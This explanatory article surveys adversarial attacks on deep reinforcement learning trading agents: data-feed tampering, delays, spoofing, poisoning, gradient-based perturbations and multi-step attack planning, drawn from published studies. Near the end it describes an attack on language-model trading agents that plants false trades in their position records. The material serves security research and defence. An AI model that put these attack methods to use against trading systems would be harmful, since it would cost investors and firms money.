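# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning trading agents: slow manipulation of portfolio decisions and its detection

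## What does a reinforcement learning trading agent do, and where can an attacker reach it?

A trading agent is a program that uses market data to choose trades, or to divide money among assets, without a human making each decision. One way to build such a program is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on past market data, adjusting it towards the decisions that would have earned the most. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the data the agent reads so that the agent's own decisions lose money, which doesn't require access to the victim's account.

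The subject combines older research on automated portfolio management with older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. As late as 2020, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, described the weaknesses of trading agents as unexplored. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Management Strategy*, noted that researchers had rarely planned long-term attacks on such systems. Long-term attacks matter because a portfolio agent makes thousands of small, linked decisions and can lose a little money on each.

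### A portfolio agent, step by step

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The state is the information the agent acts on, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from the state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the true state of the environment from the observation that reaches the agent. An adversary who falsifies market data makes the observation differ from the true state.

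The 2021 survey *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* lists algorithmic trading, portfolio management, order execution and market making as tasks for reinforcement learning agents. A much-reused design for portfolio management comes from *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017). *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* (2024) re-examines that design and extends it to the stock market.

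The agent of Jiang and colleagues traded 11 cryptocurrencies against Bitcoin, which served as cash, on the Poloniex exchange. Every 30 minutes it received the closing, highest and lowest price of each coin for each of the last 50 periods, or 3 × 11 × 50 = 1,650 numbers. Each number was divided by the coin's latest closing price so that only relative movements remained. The state consisted of these numbers and the previous period's portfolio weights, which are the shares of total wealth held in each coin and in cash. The action was a new vector of weights, which sum to one.

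Some agents also read volumes from the limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy orders (bids) and sell orders (asks) with their prices and quantities. Suppose the highest bid is for 300 units at 99.9 and the lowest ask offers 200 units at 100.1. If a trader adds a bid for 1,000 units at 99.8, the last traded price does not change, but the visible demand more than quadruples. The trader may cancel the bid a second later. Jiang and colleagues left the book out because the full order history was too large to process, so changes to order volumes alone cannot affect their agent.

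Wealth follows from prices and weights. Let $y_{i,t}$ be the price relative of asset $i$, its price at the end of period $t$ divided by its price at the start; for cash it is always one. With weights $\mathbf{w}_{t-1}$ at the start of the period, wealth grows by the factor $\mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{t-1}$, and over the whole run

$$p_{\text{final}} = p_0 \prod_t \mu_t \,(\mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{t-1}),$$

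where $\mu_t$, a number slightly below one, is the fraction that remains after commission. The reward for a period is the logarithm of that period's factor, $r_t = \ln(\mu_t\, \mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{t-1})$. Logarithms turn products into sums, so an agent that maximises its average reward also maximises its final wealth.

Commission depends on how far the agent moves its weights. Price movements shift them even when nobody trades, and by the end of the period they have drifted to $w'_{i,t}$. The agent pays for the distance from there to its new choice:

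$$w'_{i,t} = \frac{y_{i,t}\, w_{i,t-1}}{\mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{t-1}}, \qquad 1-\mu_t \approx c \sum_{i \geq 1} \left| w_{i,t} - w'_{i,t} \right|.$$

The sum, taken over the non-cash assets, is the turnover, and $c$ is the commission rate. Jiang and colleagues set $c$ to 0.25%, the highest rate that Poloniex charged. They compute the exact $\mu_t$ by iteration because commission reduces the wealth that the agent is allocating.

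Take a portfolio worth 10,000, held in cash and two other assets.

| | Cash | Asset A | Asset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Price relative | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Weight after the price movement | 0.197 | 0.513 | 0.290 |
| New weight from the policy | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Change that incurs commission | none | 0.213 | 0.210 |

Wealth grows to 10,000 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 1.04 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 10,140. Turnover is 0.423, so the commission is 0.25% × 0.423, or 0.106% of wealth, which comes to 10.72. Calculating the commission exactly, by iteration, changes the result by less than one cent. The agent is left with 10,129.28, and its reward is ln(1.01293) = 0.01285.

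An agent that reshuffled its portfolio this heavily in each of the day's 48 half-hours, losing a tenth of a percent each time, would lose about 5% of its wealth daily to commission alone. An adversary can therefore do damage just by causing needless trading, without steering the agent into a falling asset.

Jiang and colleagues assume that every order fills immediately at the last price and that the agent's own trades never move the market. They can therefore use the same price history to score any sequence of actions, and the value of an action is just its immediate reward. They name these assumptions as the main weakness of the work. The previous portfolio weights are part of the next state, so a decision misled by an attack carries over into the next one, but the agent's training objective treats each period's reward separately.

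Some agents are trained without transaction costs. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026) assumed none in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, a J.P. Morgan study first presented at a workshop in 2023. They trained their agent on 60 days of daily returns for sector indices of the S&P 500, added three indicators of market volatility to the state, and rewarded risk-adjusted return instead of wealth. An attack that caused only needless trading would appear to have no effect in that simulation, even though it could cost a real account money.

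### Inside the policy

Jiang and colleagues gave each coin its own copy of one small network. A copy takes the price history of a single coin, together with that coin's previous weight, and returns a score $s_i$ for its likely growth in the next period. A softmax function turns the scores, along with a bias term for cash, into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The copies share all their parameters, hence the name Ensemble of Identical Independent Evaluators (EIIE). *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) describes this as a single evaluation function applied to each asset independently. An earlier network by the group that developed EIIE processed all the coins together and learned to avoid those with a bad record, even when they had begun to rise. A shared evaluator can't learn to avoid particular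 coins because it can't identify which coin it is scoring.

That sharing may also help an attacker, although Jiang and colleagues did not study attacks. A pattern of false prices that raises one coin's score should also raise the score of another coin with a similar price history. Because of the softmax, raising one coin's score also reduces the weight of every other coin, even if the attacker hasn't altered their data.

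Researchers judge such agents first by accumulated portfolio value, which is final wealth divided by starting wealth. This measure ignores risk, so they usually also report maximum drawdown and the Sharpe ratio. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a fraction of the peak. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

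In a test on data from September and October 2016, the version of EIIE built on a convolutional network multiplied its wealth by 29.7, with a maximum drawdown of 22.4%. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.087 per half-hour, or about 11.5 when scaled to a year by the usual square-root rule. An equal holding of all the assets lost 18% over the same 51 days. Results this large deserve suspicion because they depend on perfect fills in a young and volatile market. When an attack wipes out a victim's profit in a simulation, that profit may have depended on the same conditions. Wealth, drawdown and Sharpe ratio also don't measure the loss an attack causes, which is the difference between the agent's result and what it would have earned on true data.

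### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the victim's input, chosen in order to alter its decision. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x} J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss function used in training. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each input number would increase $J$. FGSM shifts every number in its direction by the same amount, $\epsilon$. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, a shift of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the classification of a photograph. A portfolio has no correct label, so an adversary must replace $J$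 with another quantity, such as the distance between the portfolio weights the agent would have chosen and those it chooses after the input is changed.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with an average absolute weight of $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs. An EIIE evaluator takes 150 prices as input. On a linear approximation with equal weights, a perturbation aimed this way would shift its score about 12 times as far (the square root of 150) as random errors of the same size typically do, because random errors mostly cancel. Resistance to ordinary noise in the data is therefore poor evidence of resistance to an adversary.

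An iterated version of FGSM takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and keeps the total change within $\epsilon$. It usually finds more effective perturbations. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) instead searched for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. Their method minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the network gives that answer. It needs much more computation than FGSM, but it succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

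Carlini and Wagner use three measures of how small a change is: the number of inputs changed, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs, and the largest change to any one input. An attack budget is a limit on such a measure or on how often the adversary may act. For images, these distances serve as a proxy for what a human viewer would notice. Market data must also satisfy constraints of their own. For example, a closing price cannot be above the period's high or below its low. Faghan and colleagues corrected the perturbed prices for their simpler agent to respect such limits. They also altered only the newest entry in the window and kept successful alterations in later windows.

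Leaving a false price in the history makes the attack more realistic. In a 50-period window, the false price stays in the input for 49 further decisions, and an attacker who later restored the true value would leave a history that contradicts the agent's earlier records. An attacker who changes the stream of new prices can alter three numbers per coin each half-hour, while one who changes the finished input can alter all 150 per coin. The plain FGSM formula assumes access to the finished input. However, the program of Jiang and colleagues divides a coin's whole history by the latest close, so a false closing price in the stream rescales the coin's entire row.

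Attacks also differ in how much the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the victim's network and can compute the gradient directly. In a gray-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its trained parameters. The EIIE design, for example, is public. In a black-box attack, the adversary has access only to inputs and outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption by arguing that an adversary can train a substitute network on the victim's observed outputs, attack the substitute, and then use the same attack on the victim. Faghan and colleagues similarly argue that an adversary can turn a black-box target into a white-box one by imitating its observed policy. This argument is weaker for a trading firm than for an image classifier that anyone can query. Most exchanges publish trades without names, and an outsider rarely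 knows which data the victim uses, so even matching the victim's inputs to its decisions is hard.

### The routes in

Faghan and colleagues mapped where an adversary could reach a trading agent that is already running. Its inputs come from exchanges, market indicators and social media, and each source is exposed in a different way. The reward channel is harder to reach because it usually runs through the owner's bank accounts or portfolio records. For anyone trying to detect an attack, whether a true copy of the data survives elsewhere matters as much as what the attacker can access.

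| Route | What the adversary needs | Does a clean copy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data feed | A position between the exchange and the agent, inside the data supplier, or inside the agent's own data processing | Yes, at the exchange and in feeds that take another path |
| Delayed data feed | The means to slow or flood a connection, with no knowledge of the policy | Yes; the values are true but old |
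| Real orders | A trading account, capital, and acceptance that some orders may execute | No; the orders really stood in the book |
| False news | A channel that the agent, or the traders around it, will read | Not of the feed, though other sources may contradict the story |
| Poisoned training data | Access to the archive, or to the live data of an agent that keeps learning | Often for the archive, but not for the policy already trained on it |

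Altering the agent's data feed is the attack closest to the image experiments. The adversary intercepts an observation and passes on a changed one, a man-in-the-middle attack. Faghan and colleagues cite an industry review in which 64% of the trading applications examined used unencrypted channels for authentication and trading data. The review covered popular desktop, mobile and web platforms, so it is weak evidence about a firm with its own line to an exchange. Delaying an observation takes less skill than altering it. Faghan and colleagues modelled the delay as an observation that arrives one step late. Every number in it was correct a moment earlier, so a check for implausible prices would not catch it, but a trustworthy clock or a second feed would.

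Poisoning alters the policy during training instead of a decision at run time. Faghan and colleagues report earlier work by Behzadan and Munir in which agents attacked during training, with a probability between 0.5 and 1 at each observation, failed to recover their performance on clean data afterwards. An agent like that of Jiang and colleagues keeps training as it trades, adding each new price movement to its training set, so a false price can mislead the current decision and then affect later training. A single false price would probably have a slight effect on that training, because their sampling rule favours recent data only mildly. A batch of data about 289 days old is still half as likely to be selected as the newest.

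False news can affect a trading agent directly or through prices. An agent that uses social-media sentiment takes in the story as part of its input. An agent that uses only prices is still affected if other traders believe the story and move the market. The resulting prices are genuine, so a second price feed would show the same ones.

The same holds for real orders, including spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they execute, to give a false picture of supply or demand. The cost of moving a market depends heavily on its size. Jiang and colleagues observe that small cryptocurrencies take less money to move than traditional markets, and they chose the most heavily traded coins partly so that their own agent would have a negligible effect on the market. Every subscriber receives the same order book, so comparing data suppliers does not reveal the manipulation.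 An exchange that knows the account behind each order could reconstruct the book without the adversary's orders, but the orders that other traders placed in response would remain.

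## How does an attack planned over many steps differ from altering single inputs?

An adversary who plans over many steps tries to make the victim's total result over the whole run as low as possible, while one who treats each input separately looks for the change that most disturbs the victim's next decision. Planning ahead can mean leaving many decisions alone, or causing a small loss now to make a larger one possible later. Research on attacking reinforcement learning traders began with attacks that treat each input separately.

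### Disturbing one decision at a time

Faghan and colleagues attacked two deep Q-network agents. A Q-network estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent picks from a list of possible trades, whereas the agent of Jiang, Xu and Liang outputs a full set of portfolio weights.

The simpler agent held at most one share and traded on Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. Its input was the last ten one-minute bars (high, low and closing prices relative to the opening price), its position, and the profit or loss on that position. It could buy, wait or sell. The other agent ran in TensorTrade, an open-source framework that traders also use on live exchanges. It started with 10,000 dollars and 10 bitcoin and used hourly data from the start of 2020. Its input was the last 20 values of three features (the change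 in the logarithm of the price and two technical indicators of trend and momentum). It had 181 actions because each combination of direction, trade size and exit rule counted separately.

The attack that needed the least effort was a delay. At each step, the newest entry arrived one step late with a probability of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. Faghan and colleagues call the effect significant but show it only as curves of total reward. They argue that an action chosen on old data can earn at most as much as the best action for the current data. That is true, but a trained agent doesn't always find the best action, so a delay could occasionally help it by luck.

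Delay can do a different kind of harm during training. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) delayed the rewards sent to agents during Q-learning, so that the agents credited them to the wrong actions. Even crude versions of the attack produced policies with very low reward, and forcing rewards to arrive in their original order did not stop it. A trading agent is vulnerable to this attack only if it keeps learning from its results rather than using a frozen policy.

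Faghan and colleagues assumed that the attacker in their perturbation attacks had full knowledge of the network. Against the simple agent, they tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) up to five times per step, raising the perturbation limit from 0.01% to 0.1% of the opening price. They also tried the Carlini-Wagner method. The table gives the attempts that failed.

| Probability of attack at each step | Simple agent, FGSM | Simple agent, Carlini-Wagner | TensorTrade agent, FGSM | TensorTrade agent, Carlini-Wagner |
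|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 of 286 (2%) | 163 of 329 (50%) | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 176 of 3,349 (5%) | 1,751 of 3,016 (58%) | 25 of 26 | 17 of 17 |
| 0.5 | 3,329 of 15,818 (21%) | 9,358 of 15,979 (59%) | 117 of 123 | 110 of 114 |
| 1.0 | 10,778 of 31,779 (34%) | 18,716 of 31,779 (59%) | 236 of 242 (98%) | 240 of 246 (98%) |

The two agents' failure rates are not comparable because any change of action counted as a success against the simple agent, while the attack on TensorTrade had to change the type of action, for example from buying to selling. A switch from a small purchase to a large one therefore counted as a failure against TensorTrade.

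Another surprising result is that the Carlini-Wagner method did worse than FGSM against the simple agent, although it is much stronger on images. Faghan and colleagues gave it only 100 iterations and large steps to save computation, then adjusted its output to keep the prices plausible. Its changes were not always small. In one successful case, the price rose 0.7% between the start and end of a minute, but the altered data showed the agent a rise of 0.02%.

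They also tried to force particular actions. At a probability of 1.0, FGSM failed in 16,000 of 31,779 attempts to make the simple agent take the action it valued least, and Carlini-Wagner failed in 30,779. On TensorTrade, none of the 249 Carlini-Wagner attempts at that probability produced the exact action the attacker wanted.

These attacks target each decision separately, but their effects overlap because successful alterations stayed in the agent's history. A false bar remained in the simple agent's input for nine more decisions, and a false entry remained in TensorTrade's for 19. If an old alteration was already changing the current action, the attacker left that step alone. FGSM's failure rate against the simple agent rose from 2% to 34% as attacks became more frequent. Faghan and colleagues do not discuss this rise, but the overlap may explain it, because at high frequencies most attempts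 start from a window that earlier attempts have already changed.

The victims' monetary losses are harder to establish. For the untargeted FGSM attacks on TensorTrade, the axis of the net-worth chart extends only to a difference of −250, against a starting portfolio of 10,000 dollars and 10 bitcoin. For the targeted attacks, it extends to −2,000. Total reward is a poor substitute for net worth because the TensorTrade agent's reward came from a Sharpe ratio, which divides by the volatility of returns and so probably becomes very large when returns barely vary. The agent's total reward was on the order of 100 million. Faghan and colleagues note that changes in total reward need not reflect changes in net worth.

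### One alteration reused for weeks

Computing a new perturbation for every input takes time, and the market may move before it is ready. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) avoided this delay in *Taking Over the Stock Market* by computing a single perturbation in advance and adding it to every later input. They attacked three neural networks of different designs, not reinforcement learning agents. The networks predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and a separate rule would then turn the prediction into a trade.

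Each input covered 25 minutes of prices and volumes for an S&P 500 stock, which the program condensed into 17 features. The attacker wanted the network to predict a rise whatever the market was doing. To find a perturbation that would do this, Nehemya and colleagues started from zero and went through past samples in batches. Whenever too few samples in a batch produced the prediction "rise", they added the smallest change that would correct this, then shrank the total to the size limit if necessary. They stopped once the perturbation worked on a large enough share of all the samples. They used 120 samples from three trading days at the start of January 2018, then tested the perturbation on 200 new samples from each of the following six weeks. Half of these test samples preceded a rise and the other half a fall.

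The perturbation changed closing prices by about 0.02% on average, or roughly 4 cents on a $141 stock. Across five large stocks, it made the networks predict a rise more than 92% of the time on average. In a test on 15 stocks, it flipped 40% to 44% of predictions, while random changes of the same size flipped 16% to 18%. Flipping about 40% of predictions is enough to raise the share of predicted rises above 90%, because an unbiased network would already predict a rise for roughly half of a balanced sample.

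Perturbations computed on one network fooled the other two in 93% to 95% of cases. Nehemya and colleagues say the likely reason is that the networks shared their data preparation and some of their code. The result is therefore more of a concern for popular open-source trading programs than for systems that firms have built independently.

The effect faded gradually over the six weeks, with one sharp dip in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell heavily. A perturbation computed in a calm market was less effective at producing predictions of a rise during a crash, when those predictions would have cost a trader the most.

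A fixed pattern is also hard to apply to a live feed, because it has a separate offset for each position in the 25-minute window. Each price moves back one position every minute and then needs a different offset. A broker that resends the whole history every minute could make that change, but an adversary who controls only new prices could not. Nehemya and colleagues did not face this problem because they tested windows that they had sampled separately.

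This attack lasts for weeks but involves no planning. It pushes in the same direction at every step, regardless of whether the market is about to rise or fall and what the victim holds. Nehemya and colleagues measured only predictions, so it is unknown how much money a trader would have lost.

### The attacker's own decision problem

The difference between the two kinds of adversary is a difference of objective. With victim policy $\pi$, true state $s_t$, perturbation $\delta_t$ and size limit $\epsilon$, they solve

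$$\text{step by step: } \max_{\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(s_t),\, \pi(s_t+\delta_t)\big), \qquad \text{planned: } \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two decisions are, $r_t$ is the victim's reward, and every $\delta_t$ in the planned problem must also respect the limit. As *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the step-by-step adversary may miss the lowest total reward because it takes no account of how the environment responds to the victim's actions.

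*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced a formal model for attacks planned over many steps, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of later rewards. The adversarial version adds $B(s)$, the set of false states that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. The adversary picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$ and the victim acts on it, but the next state and reward depend on that action and the true state $s$.

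If the victim's policy is frozen, it is simply part of the adversary's surroundings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, build on a proof from the earlier paper that the adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. Its actions are the false states, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The expected reward and the transition probabilities become

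$$\hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s'), \qquad \hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The victim's policy appears in both formulas because the adversary influences the world only through the victim's choice of action. The best attack then satisfies the usual equation for an optimal policy:

$$V(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big[\, \hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{s})\, V(s') \Big].$$

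The first term in the brackets is the damage done at the current step. The second is the damage that becomes possible afterwards, which an attack that plans each step separately does not account for.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent walks towards a target and must avoid traps. The agent has no neural network, only a table with the best move for every square. The adversary can replace the agent's true position with a neighbouring square. It chooses these false positions by solving its own decision problem, and repeatedly steers the agent into a trap. An attack can therefore succeed without exploiting any quirk of neural networks, because a policy that is right for the reported situation can still do badly if the report is false.

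For larger problems, the adversary can learn its attack by reinforcement learning. It proposes a perturbation, cuts it to the permitted size, lets the victim act, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing such an adversary because a neural network only approximates the best attack. They tested the attack on four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes, with the same size limit for every attack on a given robot.

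| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action at each step | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

A negative reward means the robot moved backwards. The comparison slightly favors the learned adversary, because Zhang and colleagues trained it with several settings and reported the most damaging result. Even so, the gap is wide on every robot.

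The learned adversary doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it must run the victim many times during training. A trading firm would be unlikely to allow that, so an outsider would have to train the adversary on an imitation of the victim. The outsider could use recorded prices for this if the victim's trades are too small to move the market.

The model fits a trading agent once the state includes everything that carries over from one step to the next: the true recent prices, the false prices already in the victim's window, and the victim's holdings. The set $B(s)$ then contains only windows in which the newest entry has changed. The proof requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, so it does not cover an agent that retrains as it trades, because the adversary's problem changes with each update.

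Planning probably gains less against a trader than against a robot. One wrong step may make a robot fall over and spoil everything it does afterwards, but a small trader's mistakes don't affect future prices. If trading is also free, and the adversary can alter the complete input afresh at every step, then nothing it does at one step affects the next, and it does best by causing the largest expected loss at each step separately. Planning helps only because real conditions differ. The adversary may be able to act only a limited number of times, trading costs money, false prices stay in the agent's input window, and some agents keep learning.

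Even in that simplified case, the largest change in the agent's decision does not necessarily cause the largest loss. Swapping one asset for another that is about to move by the same percentage changes the portfolio completely but costs nothing before commission. To choose a harmful change, the adversary has to forecast prices better than chance, which traders themselves find hard. Needless turnover is an exception, because it incurs commission whichever way prices move.

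### Choosing when to attack

An adversary may want to alter only a few inputs, to save effort or to avoid notice. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. A switch $b_t$ equals one if the adversary attacks at step $t$ and zero otherwise, and the total number of attacks may not exceed $\Gamma$:

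$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{where the victim sees } s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma.$$

Trying every combination is hopeless. A portfolio agent that decides every half-hour makes 48 decisions a day, and there are about 70 billion ways to pick 12 of them. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut instead. They calculated how strongly the victim preferred its favourite action to its least favourite,

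$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t),$$

and attacked only when this number reached a threshold. In the video game Pong, the victim has no strong preference while the ball is far away, and confusing it then has no effect. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, one wrong move loses the point. In five Atari games, attacks on about a quarter of the steps reduced the victim's reward as much as attacks on every step.

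The shortcut doesn't apply directly to a portfolio agent, which outputs an allocation rather than a set of probabilities. An allocation of 90% to one coin and 1% to another would look like a strong preference, but an error matters only if the two coins then perform differently. An attacker can also see a critical moment coming in Pong, but rarely in a market.

To see how much timing matters, suppose an adversary can alter two of the next four inputs, and altering each one alone would cost the victim the following share of its wealth.

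| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of altering this step alone | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

An adversary who attacks at the first two opportunities takes about 1.8%, while one who waits for steps 3 and 4 takes about 5.5% (5.4% after compounding), three times as much for the same number of alterations.

The adversary in this example knows all four costs in advance. Suppose that it knows only the cost of the current step, and that each cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 3%. It should then use an alteration only if the present damage exceeds what that alteration would be worth later. Let $W(n,k)$ be the expected total damage with $n$ steps and $k$ alterations left. With $n$ steps left, including the current one, the adversary should attack if the current cost is at least

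$$W(n-1,\,k) - W(n-1,\,k-1).$$

Working backwards from the last step gives a threshold of 1.5% at step 1. The actual cost is 1.0%, so the adversary waits. The threshold at step 2 falls to about 1.1%, because fewer chances remain, and the adversary waits again. At step 3 it has two alterations left for two steps, so saving one has no value and it attacks at both. It reaches the same 5.5% as an adversary who knew all the costs in advance, but would have done worse than that adversary with a less fortunate sequence of costs.

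The right threshold in this example changes with the time and budget left, so no single value is right throughout. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise fixed rules on similar grounds, noting that someone has to set the threshold by hand and that the rule ignores an attack's long-term effect. They also found conflicting rules in the literature. Some trigger an attack when the victim strongly prefers one action, while others trigger it when the victim's estimates for the actions hardly differ, to make the attack stealthier.

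Their alternative trains a second Q-network that decides only whether to attack at each step. When it attacks, a conventional method such as FGSM computes the perturbation. The attacking network's reward is a weighted sum of two parts. The first is the share of attacks that changed the victim's action, minus the share of steps attacked. The second measures how far the victim's accumulated reward lies below its upper bound. Only the second part would matter much in trading, because a changed action can earn money as easily as lose it.

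In 2025, researchers were still studying how to choose the moments to attack, though in games and robotics. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state critical if replacing the victim's action there with a random one greatly lowers its final result. They train a separate policy to find such states, with upper and lower limits on how many it may select. Their definition would suit a portfolio better than Lin's rule because it is based on the consequences of an action rather than the victim's preference for it. However, their adversary plays against the victim in the same environment and influences it through its own moves, without altering the victim's inputs.

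The attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters inputs. It attacks only in states whose estimated importance is in the top fraction, such as the top quarter, and only if it has attacked less than that fraction of the steps so far. The second condition stops it from using up its allowance early. The paper compares a version that shows the victim the true state between attacks with one that continues the false sequence, so that it stays consistent with what the victim has already seen. An attacker altering a price feed faces the same choice, because returning to the true price after a false one creates a jump that never happened in the market.

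An adversary can also concentrate its changes on certain inputs. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot still reached its goal when an attack spread its perturbation budget evenly over all the inputs, but failed when the same budget went mostly into the inputs describing what lay ahead. For a portfolio, the equivalent would be to concentrate on a few assets, or on closing prices alone.

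### When the losses do not simply add up

A victim's holdings carry over from one step to the next, so the costs of separate alterations can't simply be added, as they were in the four-step example. Suppose the true data would keep the victim in asset A throughout, and each alteration moves all its money into asset B. At a commission of 0.25%, selling everything and buying something else costs 0.5%, so moving into B and back costs 1.0%. The costs in the example then break down as follows.

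| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from holding B instead of A during this step | 0.0% | −0.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Commission for moving into B and back | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total if the adversary alters only this step | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

If the adversary alters both step 3 and step 4, the victim moves into B once, stays there for two steps, and moves back once. It pays the 1.0% commission only once, so it loses 4.5% rather than 5.5%. Altering steps 1 and 2 instead costs the victim just 0.8%. Waiting is still the better plan for the adversary, but both totals are smaller than the sums of the single-step losses.

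The result changes again if the victim is slow to correct its mistakes. Many portfolio agents take their previous weights as an input and have learned to avoid trading costs, so one might stay in B even after it receives true prices again. If it stays there until the end of step 4, a single alteration at step 1 costs 0.0 − 0.2 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.3%, and one at step 3 costs 4.5%. The impatient adversary does almost as well as the patient one, and neither gains from a second alteration.

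An adversary that ranked the steps by their separate costs would have dismissed step 1. That step's true cost depends on what the victim does afterwards, which the second term in the adversary's equation accounts for. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations in reinforcement learning as compounding along the victim's path, unlike those in ordinary classification. The commission example shows that alterations can also partly cancel each other in a portfolio.

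False prices that stay in the window also link the steps, because each alteration changes the input on which later ones have to work. An adversary may therefore do better by designing the alterations as a sequence. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that bases each perturbation on the preceding states, perturbations and actions over several lengths of history. On video games, simulated robots and a football game, it was only about 3% better than an existing attack that already planned for future reward. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn a model of their environment from images, also uses perturbations that are consistent over time, on the grounds that altering single frames greedily rarely builds up a lasting effect. The small margin in He and colleagues' results suggests that most of the gain comes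 from aiming at total reward, and that coordinating the perturbations adds a little more.

Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 experiment that tests these newer methods on a reinforcement learning trading agent, although Chen and colleagues planned a long-term attack on a portfolio agent in 2021. The nearest recent work is *TradeTrap* (2025), which attacks trading agents built on language models. One of its attacks adds invented trades to the file where the agent records its positions, without changing the market data. The agents then based each new decision on a false record of their holdings. Their actual holdings drifted away from where they should have been and stayed there, and the agents settled into cautious, inefficient trading rather than taking extreme risks or trading erratically.

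## What did the long-horizon attack on a portfolio agent achieve?

In a 2021 study in *IEEE Access*, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to falsify the order volumes that a portfolio agent read, and the agent lost almost all its money in simulation. The learned attacks cut its accumulated portfolio value by about 0.99 on average, compared with about 0.4 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Most of the loss was commission on needless trades. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, so the case for long-horizon attacks on portfolio agents depends heavily on this one study.

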